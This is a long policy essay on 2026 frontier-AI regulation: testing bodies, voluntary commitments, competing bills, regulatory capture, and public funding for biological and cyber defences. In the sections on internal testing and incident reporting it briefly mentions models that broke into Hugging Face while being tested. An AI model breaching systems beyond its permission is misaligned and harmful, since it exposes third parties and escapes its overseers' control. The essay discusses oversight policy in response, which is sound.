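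A state can also allow rivals to cooperate. Competitors that share information may worry about antitrust law, and OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can exchange warnings and test methods. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would provide some of that certainty by letting AI companies share information about security threats, according to Sen. Adam Schiff's office (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). One such threat is distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

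The companies have the models, the computing power and most of the specialists, while the government still lacks much of what it needs. OpenAI's recommendations for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, include permanent legal status, a proper budget, faster hiring at competitive pay, access to classified computers, and temporary government posts for AI researchers.

CAISI's budget depends on Congress. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that a draft bill from June would have provided $300 million and had CAISI evaluate frontier models for three years. That is about 0.25% of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in a single funding round.

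Money alone would not be enough, because some of the necessary tests have not been invented. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that published a marked-up copy of OpenAI's blueprint, points out that the blueprint relies on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not exist yet. Measures of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, do not exist yet either. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track recursive self-improvement, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides.

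### What has Washington done so far?

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models, which a report on ArcaMax calls voluntary. The government would get access to the models up to 30 days before release, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

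On June 12, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which normally limit what American companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will not treat the government's next request as optional.

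Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the order in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He argues that if a test result were alarming enough, the national security agencies would act whether or not a law authorised them to, and the major companies would cooperate, so on this view the government can already stop a dangerous model.

But the government can do so without disclosing its criteria. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. A developer therefore cannot know which test result would make it lose a product, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats all developers alike. This matters a lot for Anthropic, because the president had told federal agencies in February to stop using its technology. The June withdrawal may have been unrelated to that dispute, but the secrecy makes a connection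 hard to rule out.

The administration's other main instrument is an agreement. On September 29, 2026, the White House and several AI companies released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia, as reported by Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. It contained four commitments and no dates. In December the companies and the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, agreed on the following deadlines:

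- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These deadlines are easy to meet. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, write undemanding standards for itself in January, and still meet every deadline.

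Voluntary promises about safety have failed before. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Salvaggio writes that the team received 1% to 2%, on ageing hardware, before the company dissolved it. No regulator could enforce the promise, because OpenAI had made it only to the public. The White House accord is somewhat stronger, because the companies made their promises to a government that has already pulled two models from the market. It is unclear whether the government would pull a model over a late audit.

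International agreements are weaker still. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

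### What do the companies propose?

OpenAI writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Its blueprint would make testing mandatory for the most capable models, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards before public release and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

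CAISI could never block a release. If it missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI could test ten models a year and developers submitted fifteen, five would reach the public untested. Developers would partly control how many went untested, because they choose how many models to submit and when.

The case for this design is decent. An agency with no deadline can block a product simply by being slow, and companies discover some faults only after people start using a model. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, likes the idea of a civilian agency running mostly unclassified tests, because that makes testing less likely to turn into licensing. He worries more about the executive order, which makes the process classified.

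Mowshowitz would accept a test with a time limit, but says the blueprint doesn't address the obvious problem of what to do if a model fails badly. OpenAI wants "meaningful accountability mechanisms" and would not give developers blanket liability protection. But Mowshowitz argues that million-dollar fines would be far too small, and that even billion-dollar fines would probably not be enough unless the government could also force a company to comply.

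One part of OpenAI's blueprint would put some pressure on developers even without a power to block their systems. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and to stop buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. Setting conditions on government purchases is a standard tool of industrial policy. It would give developers that want defence contracts a reason to wait for their test results, though those that sell mainly to consumers would have much less reason to do so.

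In return for federal rules, OpenAI wants Congress to preempt (override) state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that Congress would likely override state laws before a federal testing system was ready, because it can cancel a law in a single sentence but building the system takes years. Illinois's audits, for example, start in 2028, so an early override could cancel them before the first one took place.

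Anthropic also published a framework in June. By October it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained and published the draft. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

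Requiring the government to go to court would protect developers from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the process need not be slow. The harder problem is that the government would have to prove the danger was imminent, and most of the evidence is on the developer's own servers.

Microsoft's December framework, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), would give governments much more power. It would require government testing before the most advanced models are released. Companies would contribute their expertise from the start, but governments would keep authority over "requirements, oversight, and consequential decisions". Legislators would also create a set of increasingly strong powers in advance. The milder ones are demands for information, further tests, monitoring and conditions on how a company deploys a model. The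 more severe ones are restrictions on resources such as computing power, or "stronger public control".

The proposal is not an obvious attempt to escape regulation, though Microsoft has its own interests in it. Limits on the most advanced models would bind its competitors first, because other companies make the strongest ones. But Microsoft also sells computing power to AI developers, and it would lose sales if governments restricted how much those developers could buy.

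### What would Congress require?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which the article calls a remarkable political shift.

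The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June. Under that draft, CAISI's director would have licensed private "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the shorter FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan issued an updated summary on November 19, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

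The office of Rep. Trahan, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), set out the July version in detail. It sorts developers by size:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue, and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register with the government |
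| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Keep a licensed verifier on hand, with access to unredacted records at any time |

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the government must justify the order, and the developer can then go to court. Violating an order carries penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations are a crime.

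A company that ignored a 90-day order could face up to $900 million in fines. That is less than 2% of the assets of the hypothetical developer in the section on liability, which has $50 billion, so the threat of prosecution would probably deter such a company more than the fines would.

The July bill's safety standard is lenient. Verifiers would check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the invented developer's model, with its 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, also produces $10 billion a year in benefits. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the model would pass even if the developer refused to buy the $200 million safeguard that would save society $500 million a year. Under a better standard, verifiers would check whether any further precaution is worth its cost.

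Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Like FRONTIER, the act would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to keep humans meaningfully involved in AI research and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

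| Design | Who tests | Who decides on release | What can happen after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | The company | Nothing binding |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The company | CAISI recommends changes, and the company publishes its response |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | The company, unless a court steps in | The government can ask a court to block the model |
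| Microsoft's framework | The company, outside assessors and the government | The government, for the most consequential decisions | Stricter measures in stages, up to limits on computing power |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | The company, unless the Commerce Department steps in | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government | The company gets no approval and cannot release the model |
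| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The company, if the model meets federal standards | The Secretary of Commerce can block the model |

### Would the largest companies capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves. Crews expects this from AI industrial policy, arguing that grants, partnerships and incentive programmes are "prone to capture and cartelization" because they require officials to pick favourites. The favoured firms would get subsidies and seats on standards boards, while smaller firms would be burdened with paperwork. Crews also cites a remark in The Economist that dominant firms can benefit commercially from alarm about AI.

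Crews was responding to OpenAI's April paper on industrial policy. The June blueprint has some of the same features, including federal grants for organisations that assess AI companies and common standards for those assessments.

Compliance costs would favour large firms if every AI company had to be audited. A moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million, which is a fifth of annual revenue for a company with $5 million and 0.02% for one with $5 billion. But the July FRONTIER Act requires audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For them, the audit would cost at most about 0.3% of a typical year's AI spending. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, described it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) as aimed at only a "handful of companies".

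Differences between state rules could cost a small company more than any single rule. Representative Scott Peters, another sponsor, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. The three current bills lose most of the benefit of uniform standards because they let states set stricter rules. But this also means that a lobbyist who weakens the federal rules can't use them to cancel stronger state ones.

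Licensing would help established firms the most. If nobody can release an advanced model without approval, companies with experienced compliance departments and contacts at the agency have an advantage over newcomers. They can also press for tests that suit their own models. Crews's objection therefore applies more strongly to the MONITOR Act than to the other two bills.

OpenAI's blueprint avoids licensing, which looks more like an attempt to preserve the company's own freedom to release models than to keep competitors out. That can also be regulatory capture, since a captured regulator may simply be weak.

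Salvaggio suspects something like this, based on OpenAI's record. California's 2024 Senate Bill 1047 would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols, protected whistleblowers, and created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did. OpenAI's April paper then proposed several of the same measures. Salvaggio adds that OpenAI also tried to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act.

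Salvaggio acknowledges a more sympathetic reading, that OpenAI objected to a single state regulating the matter, or to the bill's details. The June blueprint fits that reading, because it praises state laws and asks Congress to adopt their common elements nationally. But it also fits a plan to replace state laws with a federal law that cannot stop a release. OpenAI could settle the question by supporting a federal bill that includes the power to block releases and leaves state laws in place.

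Crews and Salvaggio both distrust the partnership between OpenAI and the state, but they would fix it in opposite ways. Crews wants the government to stop subsidising AI, indemnifying contractors and setting rigid industry-wide standards, so that companies have less to capture. Salvaggio objects that OpenAI has undermined concrete public rules while advertising vaguer ones. Crews's remedy would work better against favouritism in grants and contracts, but it would do little about a dangerous model that a company built with its own money and wanted to release.

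Some opponents of heavy regulation see merit in the companies regulating themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. Companies can update such standards quickly, without new legislation.

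The other common defence is that only the companies know enough to write sensible rules. Microsoft wants governments to build on practices the industry is already developing. Even Crews, who does not want to help OpenAI, doubts that federal agencies reliably have the expertise.

The companies' knowledge of their own systems is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't do much to justify letting them decide. Outsiders can learn a lot when they have access, as METR did at Anthropic. Governments also regulate reactors and aircraft whose builders know them better than any inspector does. The knowledge gap is a reason to pay for good inspectors and give them access.

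Supporters of binding rules point to social media. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress failed there by letting technology companies regulate themselves. Schiff wants the law to require independent monitors inside AI companies. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also wants to ensure that AI labs make decisions in the public interest. Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

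### Which designs keep public authority real?

A regulator can have strong powers and still have little influence if companies may proceed whenever it does nothing. American merger law avoids this problem while keeping a deadline. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, then may go ahead if they have heard nothing. But officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents, and can sue to stop the deal. OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI a deadline but neither of those powers.

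Drug approval has the opposite default, since a drug stays off the market even if the Food and Drug Administration misses its target date for reviewing it. After long delays, Congress passed a law in 1992 that made drug companies pay fees to fund more reviewers. AI developers could pay similar fees, which would make both delays and untested releases less common. An agency that depends on fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them, so Congress would have to set the amounts and keep companies from withholding payment after a bad result.

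For AI, a sensible compromise would be a firm deadline that CAISI could extend once if it found a specific danger or the developer had been slow to provide access. That would prevent endless delay and keep developers from getting a model released untested by submitting it when CAISI is busy.

A regulator also needs to know what happens before a model is released. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time, and a check before public release can miss this kind of accident. OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this with periodic outside assessments of powerful systems that companies use internally. The SAFE AI Act would require a test before internal use, and the July FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend that use.

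The power to suspend a model is worth less if nobody tells the official who has it. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a close reading of the July FRONTIER Act from the Canary Institute, finds several weaknesses of this kind:

- The duty to alert the Secretary covers only the verifiers of very large developers, roughly five companies. Below that tier, incident reports go to a new Under Secretary, who need not pass them on.
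- The bill gives the Under Secretary no subpoenas and no other power to investigate, so the government learns only what the developer volunteers.
- It provides no money.
- It drops the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers, although any employee could use its confidential channel to report an incident.
- The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

The last point will matter more as training becomes more efficient. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, it will fall below the threshold, and the Under Secretary will be unable to extend the law to cover it.

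The post compares two American investigative bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can compel people to hand over evidence. It has survived administrations of both parties for about sixty years because Congress established it by law. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created under an executive order in 2022, had no such power. It did good work on a break-in at Microsoft, but in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo while it was investigating another attack. CAISI's role under the executive order and the task force behind the White House accord could disappear just as easily.

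Public authority also needs limits so that whoever is in office can't use it however they like. The June withdrawals show that a government can stop a model with a law written for something else. Under the July FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Each order would have to include reasons and expire, and the developer could challenge it in court. An administration could still give a different reason, such as espionage, and use export controls again. But it would have to defend that reason, and courts would have a clearer rule to compare it with.

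These protections are hard to reconcile with classified testing. The government's most valuable contribution is its knowledge of weapons, and nobody should publish the steps at which a model was most helpful to a poisoner. But the Commerce Department could keep the test details secret and still publish the order, the type of risk and the legal basis. It could show the details to a judge and a few members of Congress with security clearance.

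On paper, the SAFE AI Act gives the public the most control, because the government would set the standards, run the tests and be able to stop a release. Adding FRONTIER's expiry dates and hearings would make it stronger still. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", so a weak federal regulator would not prevent a state from setting stricter rules.

Its main drawback is delay. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown more than twentyfold by then. Until those measures start, the Secretary could halt a model but would have no government evaluators inside the companies to warn that it was dangerous. The auditors that the six companies have promised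 to hire by December 31 could fill part of the gap, provided their contracts let them call the Commerce Department without asking the client first.

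## Can public investment in defences limit the harm from misuse?

A government can order an American company to withdraw a model, but it can't recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can copy, to approach the capabilities of today's best models and become widely available. Anthropic, quoted by Security Affairs, also expects many companies to build models as capable as its Mythos Preview soon, and admits that no company has safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, an OpenAI policy official warns that even mid-tier systems can already give malicious groups a meaningful advantage.

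Defences work whichever model the attacker used. The expected damage from misuse is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average damage per success. If cheap models triple the number of attempts but better defences cut the success rate by two thirds, the expected damage stays the same.

This argument is convenient for AI companies, because it makes any single release look less important and they sell defensive tools. It also understates what one developer can do. A leading developer that holds back a model for six months gives everyone else that long to prepare, a period OpenAI calls the defender's window. But the delay helps only if somebody uses it to fix weaknesses, so restricting models and funding defences work better together than either does alone.

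### Why do markets leave gaps?

Externalities weaken the incentive to pay for defences, as they do for safety research. Much of the world's software relies on open-source libraries, free code that is often maintained by a few volunteers. Thousands of companies would benefit if someone paid to check such a library, but each would prefer that another company paid. A water utility may have little money for security, and it faces less pressure to improve because its customers cannot switch to a safer supplier.

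The gap is wider in biology. A hospital that spots a new disease a week early mostly protects people elsewhere, and it can't charge them for that. A drug company that develops a treatment for a disease nobody has caught yet has no customers. If an outbreak comes, governments will press the company to sell cheaply, so it has good reason to work on other drugs.

### How can a government buy something that does not exist yet?

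Governments can fund research with grants, or buy finished products and attach conditions to the purchase. They can also make an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, so that firms will develop it.

Suppose a drug company could spend $600 million developing a new antiviral, with a 30% chance of success. The drug would sell very little without an outbreak, so the company declines. The government then promises to pay $2.4 billion for 20 million courses of treatment if the drug meets a set standard. Making the courses would cost $200 million, so success would bring the company $2.2 billion. A 30% chance of that is worth $660 million, slightly more than the research costs, so the company goes ahead. If the drug fails, taxpayers pay nothing.

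With grants of $600 million per project, taxpayers would pay $2.2 billion per working drug, counting failures and manufacturing, provided that officials choose good projects. If they choose projects with a 15% chance of success, the cost rises to $4.2 billion. The purchase promise makes use of what companies know about their own research, because a company that knows its chance is only 15% expects to earn $330 million and stays away.

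A government promise to buy a product once it is developed also has drawbacks. A small company may be unable to raise $600 million on the basis of that promise, so grants suit early research better. Officials must describe the product years in advance. Companies also have to trust the buyer. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and companies that remember this will want a legally enforceable contract.

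In the best-known advance market commitment, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund added a subsidy for the early doses. GSK and Pfizer signed up in 2010. By 2018 nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were getting the vaccine. Economists including Michael Kremer, who had helped design the scheme, estimated that the vaccine had saved about 700,000 lives in those countries.

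Some of those children would have been vaccinated anyway. But coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than it did for a rotavirus vaccine without such a fund, though the two vaccines differed in other ways. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, so the scheme mostly got companies to make more of something they already knew how to make. That makes it weak evidence that a promise of funding can lead to an invention.

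Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine is a closer precedent for a new product. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine won authorisation, and Pfizer took no American development money. But the pandemic had already started, so Pfizer could count on other buyers. A company working on a treatment for a disease that may never appear would depend much more on a government's promise to buy.

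### Where could public money stop a biological attack?

Stopping an attack costs least before the attacker has any material. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. California's Assembly Bill 1864, the screening bill that OpenAI endorsed, would also cover makers of benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the checks by buying a synthesiser.

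Screening benefits everyone, but it takes suppliers time and money, so those that skip it can charge less. Public purchasing can offset that advantage. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but an executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised. The California bill also depends on federal standards, so it can be only as strict as they are.

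If an attack gets past screening, early detection limits the damage. When infections double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks earlier means catching it when an eighth as many people are infected. The United States already tests wastewater from some aircraft and samples from travellers who volunteer. Laboratories are more likely to notice a new pathogen if they read all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for listed diseases.

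In 2004, Congress created Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for guaranteed purchases of medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines. Its first large contract, worth $877.5 million, was for an anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small company that would be paid only on delivery. VaxGen ran into technical problems and missed a deadline, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. Congress then created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to help fund development before delivery.

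In the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave BARDA about $1 billion, BioShield $825 million and the national stockpile of medical supplies $980 million. The total is about 0.01% of GDP, and it also has to cover natural pandemics and chemical and nuclear attacks. Some of the most useful purchases are fairly simple, such as good respirators and cleaner indoor air, which reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet.

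### Who is paying for cyber defence?

Much of the new money for defences comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models, training and support, which the company wants used within about six months. Priority recipients include water and power utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The main US federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity, created by the 2021 infrastructure law, also provided $1 billion, but over four years.

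The two sums are not equivalent because OpenAI's figure includes access to its own products, which may cost the company much less than the stated value. A utility also can't use that access to hire an engineer or replace a twenty-year-old controller. One of OpenAI's partners, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, passes threat warnings to thousands of public bodies. The federal government stopped funding the center in September 2025. OpenAI could end its support just as easily, and by then some utilities may depend on the company's tools.

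The June executive order on frontier models offers defenders early access instead of money. After the government reviews a new model, "trusted partners" can use it before the general public, partly to protect critical infrastructure. According to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, nobody has published criteria for choosing these partners. An earlier federal cyber partnership also lacked published criteria, and its first members were mostly the largest cloud and security companies. Those companies could probably have bought good tools anyway, unlike a small water utility.

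### What happened when AI found thousands of software flaws?

By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws recorded that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Finding more flaws helps defence only if people repair them before attackers use them.

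Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April, shows how large the gap can be. It gives companies and open-source projects access to the Mythos model to search for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source software on its own and publishes the results. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares these results with VulnCheck's count.

| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Number of flaws |
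|---|---|
| Found, including unconfirmed ones | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fix published by the maintainers | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws fixed, the lowest figure available, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Anthropic's own dashboard shows 629 fixes, including those by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report. Maintainers had therefore fixed between 4% and 12% of the reported flaws, depending on the count. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and advertises its products in the same post as its count, which may explain its harsh tone, but even 12% is low.

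Neither figure includes repairs that companies make to their own products. Anthropic says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This fits the economics, since these companies employ engineers to fix flaws and risk losing customers if flaws remain. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how many flaws they left unrepaired.

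The backlog of unfixed security findings in open-source software is growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between September 8 and November 2, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Part of the delay comes before repair starts. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them.

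Unchecked reports can take up a lot of maintainers' time. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. A programme that pays only for discovery can therefore create its own externality, because maintainers have to check the reports, often without pay. KIberblick, which runs a small search for flaws, reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. It credits this to checking each one before reporting it and supplying evidence.

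Suppose it costs $500 to find and confirm a flaw and $4,500 to repair it. A $10 million programme that funds only discovery would give maintainers 20,000 reports and no extra time to deal with them. If it also funded repairs, maintainers could fix 2,000 flaws. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so a well-run programme would start with the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used code.

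Governments have already funded repair on a small scale. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on open-source software, including curl. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest that scored AI systems on repairing flaws as well as finding them. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. That share is far higher than Glasswing's, but busy volunteers did not have to review and accept each fix in the contest.

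A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can help attackers. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches, work out the flaws they fix, and attack systems that have not been updated. Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's estimate of the share of flaws that are exploited has stayed stable at 1.4%, but at that rate, twice as many flaws would still mean about twice as many attacks to stop.

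Defenders had to act even faster in October, after OpenAI's technology helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on October 21. Large organisations can find staff for such an emergency, but smaller ones may need public money for technicians and replacement equipment more than they need another tool that finds flaws.

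### Could mathematical proof reduce the number of flaws?

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Engineers state exactly what a program must or must not do, and a mathematical proof shows that the program complies for every input the statement covers. A small, trusted program then checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that writing these proofs is well suited to AI, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI can try again.

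Labour used to be the obstacle to formally verifying software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem's tools and staff, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

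EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only 239 specified entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a modelled computing environment. Within those limits, the programs will not crash or misuse memory. Attackers commonly exploit memory misuse to take control of a computer.

A program can run without crashing and still show one patient's records to another. This is a logic bug, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can rule out a logic bug only if somebody has written down the rule it would break. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the right rules is now the hard part, because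 AI does much of the proving. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point follows from how proofs work.

Public money could pay for writing those rules for shared software, since no single user has enough reason to fund the work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends, as a lower-risk investment, verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. An advance market commitment could work unusually well here. The government could promise to pay for, say, a verified controller for water pumps, and the proof checker would largely settle whether the supplier had delivered it. The remaining difficulty, as with vaccines, is that officials have to specify the right product.

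### What should happen after an incident?

One argument for making companies report AI incidents is that the first company to learn of an incident often has good reasons not to report it, because doing so brings bad publicity while the warning benefits others. OpenAI would include near misses in the reports, since they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses.

In its June blueprint, OpenAI called for companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models". A rule with that wording might not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face a month later, because they were still being tested. By September, Lehane wanted companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models get past without permission, including during development and evaluation. That would help the victim, but others with the same weakness would also need a warning.

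Aviation encourages people to report near misses by protecting those who do. NASA has collected confidential accounts since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar system for AI would conflict with Weil's proposal for large punitive damages after near misses, because a company that might have to pay $10 billion for an incident will not report it voluntarily. Legislators could protect companies that report promptly and keep the heavy damages for those that hide what happened.

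OpenAI also wants model containment playbooks for ongoing incidents. If someone stole a model and ran it on rented computers to attack hospitals, a useful playbook would list who can declare an emergency, whom to call at each cloud company to suspend the accounts, and who warns the hospitals. In Tech Policy Press, Nemitz questions whether OpenAI's playbooks are a genuine proposal. The June blueprint recommends only that agencies study their feasibility, costs and benefits. A government could learn more by timing a drill to shut down a harmless test system spread across several cloud companies.

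Once a model's weights are public, no one can recall every copy. Containing the harm then means protecting the likely targets with patches, screening and medical supplies.

### Can defence keep pace with attack?

Defences have better prospects in software than in biology. A software repair costs almost nothing to copy, and many machines can install it within hours. A company that loses data can restore it from backups. Defenders can also search their own code for flaws before they release it. In July, a VulnCheck researcher quoted in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) judged that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Defence is weakest for the old equipment that runs pumps and power lines, because its owners may have to shut it down to update it.

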